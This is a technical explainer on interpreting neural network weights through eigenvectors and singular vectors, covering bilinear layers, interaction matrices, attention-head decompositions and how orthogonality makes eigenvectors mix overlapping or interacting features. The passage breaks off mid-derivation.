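# Why the eigenvectors of neural network weights are valid but hard to interpret

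## What does it mean to break a network's weights into eigenvectors?

Weight-based interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network computes from its parameters, with little or no use of input data. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and nearly all of them are stored in matrices. A natural approach is to split these matrices into simpler parts and examine the parts. The two standard tools for this are eigendecomposition and singular value decomposition. For the matrices that matter here, both give parts that add up exactly to the original and are built from directions at right angles to one another. But a person looking at one of these parts may find no meaning in it, even though the mathematics is correct.

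### Activations, weights and features

A network turns its input into a list of numbers, then turns that list into another, layer by layer. Each list is a vector, and its entries are the activations at that layer. Most of the computation between one layer and the next is matrix multiplication. A weight matrix W takes the vector x to Wx, and entry i of the result is the dot product of x with row i of W. If layers did nothing else, the whole network would be equivalent to a single matrix, so networks also apply a nonlinear function between the matrices, usually to each entry separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

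A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, consists of matrices with such a function between them. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, alternate MLP layers with attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. According to *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023), MLPs contain about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, so an account of the weights that omits MLPs leaves out most of the model.

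It would be convenient if each entry of an activation vector (each neuron) stood for one recognisable thing. Some do, and researchers call these monosemantic. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual working assumption is therefore that a feature, a property of the input that the network represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space rather than to a neuron. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, write this "linear representation hypothesis" as an approximate sum:

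h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here h is the activation vector, each d is the direction of one feature (such as "mentions a dog"), and each a is the strength of that feature on the current input. The survey also illustrates why individual neurons can be misleading: a choice of coordinates alone can make them polysemantic, meaning that each responds to more than one feature. If two features lie along the axes of two neurons and both features are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron then responds to both features, although the two directions are still perpendicular and no information is lost.

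Overlap between feature directions is more serious, because no rotation removes it. A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than m features in that space has to let some of them overlap. This is called superposition. It can work because features are mostly sparse, meaning that few are present on any one input, so the overlaps seldom do much harm. Interpretability researchers generally think the MLP layers of language models rely heavily on superposition.

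Most recent work looks for features in a network's activations. Researchers run the network on a large body of data, record the activations and search them for directions. The main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The transcoder, a related tool, learns a sparse imitation of a whole MLP layer, from input to output. These methods have found many plausible features. But a dictionary describes which features are present, not how the network forms them, as Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. The dictionary also depends on the data used to train it, and may fail on other kinds of input.

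Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) add in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that the imitation has a different mathematical form from the network, which makes it hard to trace a finding back to the weights responsible or to know which weights to edit to change the behaviour. They instead propose parameter decomposition, which learns parts that sum to the network's weights, with only a few parts needed on any one input. They compare it to singular value decomposition with more parts than the rank of the matrix (the rank is the number of parts the ordinary version needs). Parameter decomposition is less purely weight-based than eigendecomposition, which needs only the matrix. It also uses data to work out which parts matter on each input.

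### Eigenvectors and singular vectors

Multiplying a vector by a square matrix usually changes both its length and its direction. An eigenvector is a nonzero vector whose line does not change: the matrix only rescales it, and the factor is the eigenvalue. Take the matrix

S = [25 20; 20 25],

with a semicolon between the rows. It sends (1, 0) to (25, 20), which points somewhere new. But it sends (1, 1) to (45, 45) and (−1, 1) to (−5, 5). So (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 45, and (−1, 1) is one with eigenvalue 5. The two are perpendicular. After rescaling both to length one, S splits into two pieces:

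S = 45 · ½[1 1; 1 1] + 5 · ½[1 −1; −1 1]

Each piece is a column times a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind. Adding the pieces gives 22.5 + 2.5 = 25 for the top left entry and 22.5 − 2.5 = 20 for the top right, and the other entries work the same way.

S is symmetric, meaning that it is its own mirror image across the diagonal. By the spectral theorem, every real symmetric matrix splits in this way, with perpendicular eigenvectors and real eigenvalues. For other matrices, a textbook chapter, *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)*, lists three problems with eigenvectors: they are usually not orthogonal, there are sometimes too few of them, and they exist only for square matrices. The chapter's example, A = [3 0; 4 5], has eigenvalues 5 and 3, and its eigenvectors, (0, 1) and (1, −2), lie on lines only about 27 degrees apart. Many weight matrices are rectangular, so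 they have no eigenvectors.

Singular vectors get round all three problems by using two sets of directions, one for inputs and one for outputs. The same A sends the unit vector (1, 1)/√2 to √45 times the unit vector (1, 3)/√10, and it sends (−1, 1)/√2 to √5 times (−3, 1)/√10. The two input directions are perpendicular and so are the two output directions. The strengths √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24 are the singular values, which are never negative. Again the matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces:

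A = [1.5 1.5; 4.5 4.5] + [1.5 −1.5; −0.5 0.5]

In a network, each piece can be read as measuring how much of the input lies along one direction, multiplying that amount by the strength, and producing the result along one output direction. The two examples are related because S is AᵀA, the transpose of A times A. The input singular vectors of A are therefore the eigenvectors of S, and the squared singular values of A, 45 and 5, are the eigenvalues of S.

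### What ReLU prevents

All of this applies to one matrix at a time. An MLP layer with ReLU computes ReLU(Wx). We can decompose W, but the layer's output is not the sum of the outputs its pieces would give separately. Sharkey explains the difficulty by writing the layer as m(x) ⊙ (Wx), where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and m(x) is a list of ones and zeros marking which neurons stay on. This would help explain the layer if m(x) were a simple function of the input. But the only general way to get m(x) is to compute Wx and see which entries are positive, which amounts to running the layer, so the explanation is circular.

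Single effects and pairwise interactions can miss part of what a neuron computes. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃), with each input either 0 or 1. On their own, x₁ and x₂ each produce 1, and x₃ produces 0. Together, x₁ and x₂ produce 2, so that pair has no interaction. Adding x₃ to either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each of those pairs has an interaction of −1. When all three inputs are on, summing the single effects and the pair effects gives 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = 0, but the actual output is 1. The missing 1 comes from an interaction among all three inputs. In a layer with thousands of inputs, such interactions can occur in groups of every size, which is what Sharkey means when he calls standard MLPs "fully nonlinear".

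Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) introduced the eigenvector method in *Weight-based Decomposition*, where they name these higher-order interactions as one of two obstacles. The other is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the coordinates before applying it produces a different function. Researchers therefore cannot simply replace the neurons with a more readable set of directions.

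### The bilinear layer

Sharkey's suggestion was to change the network. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps of its input elementwise and has no other nonlinearity:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

A gated linear unit, a layer common in current language models, computes (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx) for some nonlinear function σ. A bilinear layer leaves out σ and computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx). The list m(x) from the previous argument is now Wx, a linear function of the input.

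Using bilinear layers slightly reduces performance. Noam Shazeer tested them in 2020 in transformers of roughly 120 million parameters. According to Sharkey's account of the results, they did at least as well per parameter as ReLU and only slightly worse than SwiGLU, the gated unit that many leading models use. In their later paper, Pearce and colleagues found equal loss for equal training time and marginally worse loss for equal data. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers trail SwiGLU in some settings on both performance and data efficiency, and proposes a modified unit to close the gap. Converting existing models may also be possible. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, into a bilinear variant using about 105 million tokens of text,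 compared with the 3 trillion used in its original training.

What the change buys is easiest to see one hidden unit at a time. Unit a takes the dot product of x with row w of W, takes the dot product of x with row v of V, and multiplies the two numbers. Rearranged, that is

(wᵀx)(vᵀx) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x

The matrix wvᵀ has one entry for every pair of inputs, and the entry in row i and column j is the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ. These entries completely determine the unit's behaviour, which involves no products of three inputs.

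Nobody cares much about a single hidden unit, though. What one wants to explain is usually some direction u in the layer's output, such as the direction that raises a classifier's score for the digit 5. The output along u is a weighted sum of the units, so its matrix is the same weighted sum of the units' matrices:

Q = u₁w₁v₁ᵀ + u₂w₂v₂ᵀ + …

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two units. The first unit has w = (1, 2) and v = (1, 0), so it computes (x₁ + 2x₂)x₁. The second has w = v = (0, 1), so it computes x₂². The output along u = (2, −1) is twice the first unit minus the second, which equals 2x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − x₂². The corresponding weighted sum of matrices is [2 0; 4 −1].

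That matrix is lopsided for no good reason. It assigns 4 to the pair "x₂, x₁" and 0 to the pair "x₁, x₂", but x₂x₁ and x₁x₂ are the same number, so only the total of the two entries affects the output. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(Q + Qᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, ½(Q − Qᵀ). The antisymmetric part here is [0 −2; 2 0], which contributes −2x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₂ = 0 on every input. The same cancellation happens in any size of matrix. So one can drop the antisymmetric part without changing anything the layer does, and what remains is

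Q = [2 2; 2 −1]

This symmetric Q is the interaction matrix. Dropping the useless half matters more than it might seem. The lopsided version has eigenvectors (3, 4) and (0, 1), which are not perpendicular. The symmetric version describes the same function and has eigenvectors (2, 1) and (1, −2), which are, with eigenvalues 3 and −2. Only the symmetric version comes with the spectral theorem, and it is the theorem that allows the next step. With q₁, q₂, … for the eigenvectors at length one and λ₁, λ₂, … for the eigenvalues,

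xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(q₂ᵀx)² + …

We can check this on the input x = (1, 1). The two units give 3 and 1, so the output along u is 2·3 − 1 = 5. The eigenvectors contribute 3 · 9/5 = 5.4 and −2 · 1/5 = −0.4, which also sum to 5.

The decomposition has no cross terms, so each eigenvector contributes to the output independently of the others. Its contribution is its eigenvalue times the square of the input's component along it, which raises the output if the eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if the eigenvalue is negative. Because of the square, an input along q has the same effect as an input along −q, so the sign of an eigenvector has no meaning. In one of the handwritten-digit classifiers that Pearce and colleagues examined, each digit has 512 eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix of that size has 131,328 independent numbers. The decomposition replaces this table of pairwise weights with 512 squared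 terms, which a reader can sort by the size of their eigenvalues and examine from the largest down.

The same matrix also connects to features, if one already has some. Suppose x is a sum of two feature directions, a₁d₁ + a₂d₂. The output along u is then

a₁²(d₁ᵀQd₁) + 2a₁a₂(d₁ᵀQd₂) + a₂²(d₂ᵀQd₂)

Each feature has a coefficient for its effect alone, and each pair of features has one for its joint effect. We can compute all of these coefficients from the weights without running any input. This holds for any number of features, whether or not their directions are perpendicular. Sharkey calls this kind of nonlinearity "additively pairwise", and it is his main reason for thinking bilinear layers would be easier to understand.

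Stacking the matrices of all the hidden units gives a three-dimensional array, the third-order tensor B, with entries bₐᵢⱼ = wₐᵢvₐⱼ (or the average of wₐᵢvₐⱼ and wₐⱼvₐᵢ, which makes each matrix symmetric). The index a is for the output, and i and j are for the inputs. Summing over a, weighted by the components of a chosen direction u, gives Q. In practice, another matrix maps the hidden units to the layer's output, and we multiply it into B before taking this sum. Many layers also add constants called biases, which we can include by appending a 1 to x and an extra column to each weight matrix.

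The method requires an output direction u. In a shallow classifier, the final matrix supplies one direction per class. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues take directions from sparse autoencoders, which makes the method depend on data again. Without a candidate direction, one can flatten the two input indices of B into one and take the singular value decomposition of the resulting matrix. Each component then pairs an output direction with an interaction matrix, which can be split into eigenvectors.

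### The inventors' own doubts

Pearce and colleagues present the decomposition as fully equivalent to the layer's original computation, and the top eigenvectors of their image classifiers are often recognisable to a person. But they warn about orthogonality in both of their papers. In the earlier one, they point out that all the eigenvectors from one decomposition are perpendicular, so a single feature could be split among several of them, or an eigenvector might make sense only together with others that tend to be active at the same time. In the later one, they write that the eigenvectors are not guaranteed to be monosemantic. Where many eigenvalues are large, they expect that orthogonality "may limit their interpretability", and they suggest relaxing the orthogonality constraint by applying sparse dictionary learning to the tensor.

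Sharkey had raised a related concern a year earlier. He considered using singular vectors as the basic directions for describing a bilinear layer, but called the choice somewhat arbitrary because a linear map has no single correct basis. He thought that directions chosen to be statistically independent on real data might work better.

The warning is puzzling because orthogonality follows from the symmetry of Q, and making Q symmetric discards only numbers that never affect the output. A more careful method would therefore not avoid it. But features in superposition overlap, so no set of orthogonal directions can line up with all of them.

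## Why are the components orthogonal, and what makes them valid?

The proof that a symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors takes only a few lines. Suppose p and q are eigenvectors of Q with different eigenvalues, so that Qp = λp and Qq = μq. We can work out the number pᵀQq in two ways. Applying Q to q first gives

pᵀ(Qq) = μ(pᵀq)

and applying it to p first gives

(Qᵀp)ᵀq = (Qp)ᵀq = λ(pᵀq)

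The two results must agree, so (λ − μ)(pᵀq) = 0. Since λ and μ differ, pᵀq is zero, so p and q are perpendicular. The proof uses symmetry once, to replace Qᵀ with Q. That step fails for the asymmetric matrix [2 0; 4 −1] from the previous section, and its eigenvectors (3, 4) and (0, 1) are only about 37 degrees apart.

This leaves open whether there are enough eigenvectors to rebuild the matrix. The spectral theorem settles that: every real symmetric matrix with d rows has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors of length one, all with real eigenvalues. (If some eigenvalues are equal, we can still choose perpendicular eigenvectors, but the choice is no longer unique.)

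### Eigenvectors as answers to an optimisation problem

One way to prove the rest of the theorem is to find the eigenvectors one at a time. We start with the input x of length one that takes xᵀQx furthest from zero in either direction, and call it q₁. In a bilinear layer, q₁ is the unit input with the largest effect on the chosen output.

Let w be any direction perpendicular to q₁. If we move the input from q₁ to q₁ + εw, where ε is tiny, then to first order its length stays the same and the output changes by 2ε(wᵀQq₁). If wᵀQq₁ were not zero, either a positive or a negative ε would move the output further from zero, and q₁ would not have been the best choice. So Qq₁ has no component perpendicular to q₁, which means it is a multiple of q₁ and q₁ is an eigenvector.

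We then repeat the search using only inputs perpendicular to q₁. Because Q is symmetric, it maps each of these inputs to a vector that is also perpendicular to q₁, so the same argument works in the remaining d − 1 dimensions. This gives q₂, then q₃, and so on until no dimensions are left.

The interaction matrix Q = [2 2; 2 −1] is small enough to search by hand. For a unit input at angle θ, the output 2x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − x₂² equals 0.5 + 2.5 cos(2θ − 53.1°). This is furthest from zero at θ ≈ 26.6°, where it equals 3, and the direction there is (2, 1). Only one line is perpendicular to that, so the second eigenvector has to be (1, −2), whatever the output along it happens to be. (It is −2.)

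With 512 dimensions, the search for the first direction has 511 degrees of freedom, the second has 510, and the last has none. Together with the 512 eigenvalues, that makes 131,328 degrees of freedom, which is the number of independent entries in Q. If the directions did not have to be perpendicular, 512 directions and 512 strengths would have 262,144 degrees of freedom, and Q would have many other exact decompositions of the same size.

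This search uses only Q and the ordinary dot product, which defines length and angle, so what a vector means to us doesn't affect the result. If we scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way and rearranged the network's input weights to match, the eigenvalues would stay the same and the eigenvectors would change only in the order of their entries. An eigenvector that used to look like a pen stroke would now look like static, but it would solve the optimisation problem just as well.

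Training can have a similar effect. In their earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues found that digit classifiers trained without regularisation (measures that discourage overfitting) had noisy top eigenvectors, with large values at edge pixels that are rarely on. Adding noise and weight decay during training made the eigenvectors cleaner without changing the accuracy, although the spectral theorem applies with or without regularisation.

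### What the decomposition guarantees

When people call the eigenvectors a valid description of a layer, they may have any of several guarantees in mind. The most basic is exact reconstruction:

Q = λ₁q₁q₁ᵀ + λ₂q₂q₂ᵀ + …

For the small example, this is

[2 2; 2 −1] = 3 · ⅕[4 2; 2 1] − 2 · ⅕[1 −2; −2 4]

Adding up exactly to the layer's output is a weak guarantee on its own. The hidden units also do this, and researchers turned to eigenvectors because those units were hard to interpret.

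The absence of cross terms, described in the previous section, is a stronger guarantee. If c₁ and c₂ are the input's components along the two eigenvectors, the example output is 3c₁² − 2c₂², with no c₁c₂ term. The search for q₁ relied on the same fact, since wᵀQq₁ is the cross term between w and q₁, and q₁ is the best choice only if all such terms vanish. Although the formula separates c₁ and c₂, they may well rise and fall together on real inputs.

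The third guarantee is that if we keep only the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value and drop the other components, we get the closest matrix to Q of rank k or less. This is the Eckart–Young theorem. Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. In the example, keeping only the first piece gives [2.4 1.2; 1.2 0.6], at a distance of 2 from Q. Keeping the top row of Q and setting the bottom row to zero also gives a rank-one matrix, but at a distance of √5 ≈ 2.24. The theorem also holds for singular value decomposition, with singular values in place of the absolute eigenvalues.

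For any input of length one, the output of the shortened version is therefore off by at most the largest absolute value among the discarded eigenvalues. But the theorem treats all input directions equally, and real inputs are not spread evenly across them. If every input lay along (1, −2), the best rank-one approximation in the example would output zero every time and capture none of the layer's behaviour. So we have to test whether a shortened decomposition preserves a network's behaviour. Pearce and colleagues did this for a digit classifier with 300 dimensions, and lost less than 1% accuracy when they kept only ten eigenvectors per digit.

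### Matrices that are not symmetric

Most matrices in a transformer need not be symmetric. One example is an attention head's query-key matrix M, which determines how strongly one position in a text draws on another. If x is the activation at the receiving position and y is the activation at the source, the attention score is xᵀMy.

Because x and y are different vectors here, the antisymmetric part of the matrix no longer cancels as it did in xᵀQx. The matrix [0 −2; 2 0], which had no effect in the bilinear layer, gives −2 when x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), and +2 when we swap them. This change of sign could distinguish a pronoun attending to a noun from a noun attending to a pronoun, so we cannot discard the antisymmetric part.

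We could still study the symmetric part by itself, but its eigenvalues are easy to misread. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (O'Desky, 2026) reports that Migliarini had earlier looked at one head in the language model GPT-2 and found that 33 of the 64 largest eigenvalues of its symmetric part were negative. Migliarini suggested that negative eigenvalues explained the head's "self-suppressing" behaviour. O'Desky then checked all 9,512 heads in fourteen models and found that exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative in every head.

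The reason is algebraic. A head computes its score as the dot product of Ax and By, for two matrices A and B with n rows each. The symmetric part is what remains when x and y are equal, and

(Ax)·(Bx) = ¼|Ax + Bx|² − ¼|Ax − Bx|²

The right-hand side has n squares with a plus sign and n with a minus sign, which gives n positive and n negative eigenvalues unless A and B overlap in a special way. So having negative eigenvalues is not evidence that a head learned to suppress anything.

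The head's other matrix, the value-output matrix, determines what information the head moves. Eigenvectors are appealing here because a head that copies information should send some directions to positive multiples of themselves. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) extended this matrix so that its inputs and outputs both had one entry per token (a word or part of a word). The paper treated mostly positive eigenvalues as a sign of copying, and by that measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying.

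They also warned that the measure can fail, because these eigenvectors need not be orthogonal. A small matrix shows how:

[−1 2; −3 4]

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, so it appears to copy. But the −1 in the top left corner means that the first token lowers its own score. The eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (2, 3), are only about 11 degrees apart, so the first token, (1, 0), is the difference between two much longer vectors that nearly cancel, 3(1, 1) − (2, 3). The matrix doubles (2, 3) and leaves (1, 1) unchanged, so the first entry becomes 3 − 2 × 2 = −1. This could not happen with orthogonal eigenvectors, because each diagonal entry would be a sum of squares weighted by positive eigenvalues.

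Some matrices have no real eigenvectors. A quarter turn, [0 −1; 1 0], moves every vector off its own line, and its eigenvalues are the complex numbers i and −i. Complex eigenvalues also occur in trained networks. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to find which of two names appears only once in a short sequence. The model solved the task perfectly, and the query-key matrix of its first head had a real eigenvalue of about −5.2 and a complex pair of about 2.3 ± 1.6i. In suitable coordinates, the complex pair corresponds to stretching a plane by a factor of 2.8 and rotating it by 35 degrees, so it doesn't provide a single direction to interpret.

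Researchers therefore usually turn to singular vectors, which are always real and orthogonal. A similar search finds the unit vectors u and v that make uᵀMv as large as possible, then repeats, keeping each new u perpendicular to the earlier u's and each new v perpendicular to the earlier v's. For query-key matrices, *SVD-Attention* (2026) uses one set as a basis for queries and the other for keys, and the two sets generally differ. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen et al., 2026) applies the same decomposition to value-output matrices in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each pair gives a direction that the head reads from and one that it writes to.

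However, singular values no longer show whether a head copies. The identity matrix copies every input and its negative reverses every input, but both matrices have only 1s as singular values. Telling them apart requires comparing each input direction with its paired output direction.

Singular value decomposition guarantees that the pieces of a weight matrix are orthogonal and have rank one, but only experiments can show that they are interpretable. Descriptions of the pieces sometimes go beyond this guarantee. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) decomposes attention and MLP matrices this way and describes singular vectors as isolating "independent computational units", although it acknowledges that some directions remain hard to interpret. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) describes the pieces of GPT-2's MLP matrices as "orthogonal, interpretable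 rank-1 subspaces". The pieces are guaranteed to be independent only up to the next nonlinear step. Attention scores, for example, go through softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one, so removing one piece of a query-key matrix can change how much the others matter.

### More than one output

A bilinear layer's eigenvectors are guaranteed to be orthogonal only if they come from the same output direction u, because changing u changes the interaction matrix Q. In the small layer from the previous section, u = (2, −1) gives eigenvectors along (2, 1) and (1, −2). But u = (0, 1) selects the second hidden unit, which computes x₂², so its eigenvectors lie along the coordinate axes, 27 degrees from the first pair. Nothing in training particularly favors interaction matrices that share a full set of eigenvectors.

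Higher-order singular value decomposition, the flattening method from the previous section, handles all the outputs together and restores orthogonality in a different form. The output directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the flattened interaction matrices, meaning that multiplying any two of them entry by entry and summing the products gives zero. But the eigenvectors of one matrix need not be perpendicular to those of another. For example, the matrices [1 0; 0 −1] and [0 1; 1 0] are perpendicular when flattened, but their eigenvectors are 45 degrees apart.

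In a digit classifier, the most important output direction from this method separated digits with a strong vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal line, mainly 5. The next one depended on the slant of the top stroke. Less important directions were harder to describe. Pearce and colleagues judged the results no easier to interpret overall than a separate decomposition for each digit.

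Pearce and colleagues had to account for overlap between the eigenvectors of different outputs when they tried to make the classifier mislabel images by adding a pattern to them. Adding an eigenvector for the digit they wanted it to output might also activate eigenvectors for other digits, so they took a set of top eigenvectors and, for each one, computed a pattern that had a dot product of 1 with it and 0 with the others. These patterns lowered accuracy much more than randomly shuffled versions did. The eigenvector they used for the digit 3 looked like a 3, but the pattern computed from it did not.

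## Why do eigenvectors mix features that overlap or interact?

The matrix S = [25 20; 20 25] from the first section splits exactly into two pieces along its eigenvectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1). It also splits exactly like this:

S = [9 0; 0 0] + [16 20; 20 25]

Here the pieces come from the vectors (3, 0) and (4, 5), each multiplied as a column by itself as a row. The vectors (5, 4) and (0, 3) work too. If S were the interaction matrix of a bilinear layer, all three pairs would describe the same output:

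(3x₁)² + (4x₁ + 5x₂)² = (5x₁ + 4x₂)² + (3x₂)² = 22.5(x₁ + x₂)² + 2.5(x₁ − x₂)²

Each version is a sum of two squares. The eigenvectors are distinctive because moving the input along one of them changes only one of the squares. In the version on the left, increasing x₁ changes both. This property is useful, but a network's features don't need to have it. If training had produced features along (3, 0) and (4, 5), the output would be the same function, and the eigenvectors would still be (1, 1) and (−1, 1).

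### The family of exact splits

To see how many such splits there are, put the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix A, so that S = AAᵀ. Let R be any orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, for which RRᵀ is the identity. Then

(AR)(AR)ᵀ = A(RRᵀ)Aᵀ = AAᵀ = S

The columns of AR are a new set of vectors, and they rebuild S just as well. With two columns p and r, a rotation by the angle t replaces them with

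p′ = p cos t + r sin t
r′ = −p sin t + r cos t

We can rotate two feature vectors p and r into each other by an angle θ, which gives p′ = cos θ p + sin θ r and r′ = −sin θ p + cos θ r. When we add p′p′ᵀ to r′r′ᵀ, the products of p with r cancel, so the sum equals ppᵀ + rrᵀ at every angle. For p = (3, 0) and r = (4, 5), an angle of about −18.4° gives vectors along (1, −1) and (1, 1) with squared lengths 5 and 45, which are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the sum.

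Two columns leave one angle free, and 512 columns leave 130,816, one for each pair. Requiring every pair to be perpendicular fixes all these angles, as long as no eigenvalues are equal. A perpendicular split always exists because Q is symmetric, but other splits are also valid, and the network may use one of those instead.

The same ambiguity arises in random dot product graphs, a statistical model of networks such as friendships. Each node has a hidden position, and the dot product of two nodes' positions gives the probability of a link between them. *Minimax rates for latent position estimation* (2023) explains that the links determine the positions only up to an orthogonal transformation. This is usually harmless in statistics, because rotating all the positions together preserves the distances between nodes. It matters more here because we want to interpret the columns of A themselves.

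Singular vectors are no better off. Kolda and Bader (2008), in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, write a matrix as UΣVᵀ and note that (UΣR)(VR)ᵀ is the same matrix, for any orthogonal R. When the singular values are distinct, the singular value decomposition is unique, but only because its definition adds the requirement of orthogonality. (Three-dimensional arrays often have a unique decomposition without it.)

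### Eigenvalues of both signs

The interaction matrices of trained layers usually have negative eigenvalues as well as positive ones, and then the family of exact splits is stranger. Take Q = [2 2; 2 −1], with eigenvalues 3 and −2. Completing the square in two different ways gives

2x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − x₂² = 2(x₁ + x₂)² − 3x₂² = 6x₁² − (2x₁ − x₂)²

In matrix form, Q = AJAᵀ, where J is a diagonal matrix of the signs, written as 1s and −1s. We can replace A with AR without changing Q whenever RJRᵀ = J. Some ordinary rotations satisfy this condition, but so do hyperbolic rotations such as [cosh θ sinh θ; sinh θ cosh θ], which stretch the columns as well as turning them. For graphs, hyperbolic rotations change the distances between positions, so *A statistical interpretation of spectral embedding* (2017) advises against distance-based clustering of positions estimated in this way.

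If we rescale every direction to length one, the strengths in the three versions of Q are 3 and −2 for the eigenvectors, 4 and −3 for the second version, and 6 and −5 for the third. Each pair adds up to 1, but the strengths can be arbitrarily large, so some exact splits consist of two very large terms that nearly cancel. Eigenvectors avoid this because, as *Hypothesis Testing for Equality of Latent Positions in Random Graphs* (2021) shows, the factorisation from the eigendecomposition has the smallest possible sum of squared entries. That sum is 3 + 2 = 5 here, compared with 7 and 11 for the other two versions.

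This is a good reason to prefer eigenvectors, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone can recognise them. But it is weaker than it seems, because if several eigenvalues have the same sign, we can rotate their columns among themselves without changing the total. For example, the totals for the three versions of S are 9 + 41, 41 + 9 and 45 + 5, which all equal 50.

### Two features that overlap

Suppose an output responds to two features with unit directions a and b, and adds up the squares of how strongly each is present. Let c = a·b be the cosine of the angle between them. The interaction matrix is Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ, and we can find its eigenvectors by trying the sum and the difference:

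Q(a + b) = (1 + c)a + (c + 1)b = (1 + c)(a + b)
Q(a − b) = (1 − c)a + (c − 1)b = (1 − c)(a − b)

So the eigenvectors are a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c, and neither feature is an eigenvector. When c = 0.5, the features are 60° apart and a + b is 30° from each. The other eigenvector, a − b, is 60° from both a and −b.

On an input equal to either a or b, the eigenvector a + b contributes 1.125 to the output and a − b contributes 0.125. The input's component along a − b has opposite signs in the two cases, but squaring removes the sign. No list of the inputs that most activate either eigenvector could therefore separate the two features. This one output of the layer doesn't separate them either, but if a and b are things a person can name, "responds to a and to b" is a better explanation than "responds to their sum and, less strongly, to their difference".

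If the strengths are equal, the eigenvectors mix the two features even when the overlap is small. At c = 0.01 the eigenvectors are still a + b and a − b, each about 45° from the features. The vectors a and b are eigenvectors only at c = 0, but the eigenvalues are then equal, so every other perpendicular pair in the plane is also a pair of eigenvectors.

The handwritten-digit classifiers may contain an example. For the digit 1, Pearce and colleagues noticed that an eigenvector's positive and negative parts can show 1s with different slants, most clearly in the second positive eigenvector. They attribute this to the square, but a − b would look the same if a and b were two slanted strokes that share some pixels, since the shared pixels would cancel and leave one slant positive and the other negative.

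Singular vectors mix features in the same way, and overlap between the input features is enough to mix the outputs, even when the outputs are orthogonal. Suppose a weight matrix reads feature a and writes y₁, and reads feature b and writes y₂, where all four vectors have length one, y₁ and y₂ are perpendicular, and a and b have overlap c = a·b. Then W = y₁aᵀ + y₂bᵀ and WᵀW = aaᵀ + bbᵀ, so the input singular vectors lie along a + b and a − b. The corresponding output singular vectors lie along y₁ + y₂ and y₁ − y₂, with singular values √(1 + c) and √(1 − c).

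### When one feature is stronger

Real features rarely have exactly equal strengths, so a fairer test is Q = 3aaᵀ + bbᵀ, again with c = 0.5. For strengths s and t, the eigenvalues are

½(s + t) ± ½√((s − t)² + 4stc²)

which gives 2 ± ½√7, or about 3.32 and 0.68. The leading eigenvector lies about 9.6° from a, so a person who knew what a looked like would probably recognise it. The other lies about 40° from b. If we keep making a stronger while leaving b alone, the eigenvectors move as follows:

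| Strength of a | Eigenvalues | Leading eigenvector to a | Other eigenvector to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50, 0.50 | 30.0° | 60.0° |
| 3 | 3.32, 0.68 | 9.6° | 39.6° |
| 10 | 10.27, 0.73 | 2.6° | 32.6° |
| 100 | 100.25, 0.75 | 0.2° | 30.2° |

The leading eigenvector is almost the same as the strong feature, a. The other eigenvector never gets closer than 30° to the weak feature, b, because it has to be perpendicular to the leading one. Since b is 60° from a, the nearest direction in the plane perpendicular to a is 30° from b. The eigenvalue also understates b's strength. b has strength 1, but the eigenvector nearest to it has an eigenvalue of at most 0.75, and the rest of b's effect is counted in the leading eigenvalue.

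A recognisable first eigenvector is good evidence about the strongest feature, but only weak evidence that the tenth eigenvector corresponds to any feature. The tenth must be perpendicular to the nine before it, so any overlap between the stronger and weaker features affects it.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) measures how a known feature spreads across eigenspaces. It defines the feature's "spectral measure" as the share of its squared length that falls in each eigenspace. With strengths 3 and 1, feature a has 97% of its squared length along the leading eigenvector, while b has 41% along it and 59% along the other. The paper uses the matrix WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature vectors, partly because relabelling the features doesn't change it. But replacing W with WR, for any rotation R, doesn't change it either, so calculating the spectral measure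 requires the feature vectors, not just WWᵀ.

### Two features that interact

Overlap is not the only cause of mixing. Let a and b now be perpendicular, with length one, and let the output be their product, (a·x)(b·x). If each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), the output is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise, so this is an AND gate. Its symmetric interaction matrix is

Q = ½(abᵀ + baᵀ)

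Multiplying by the sum and the difference gives

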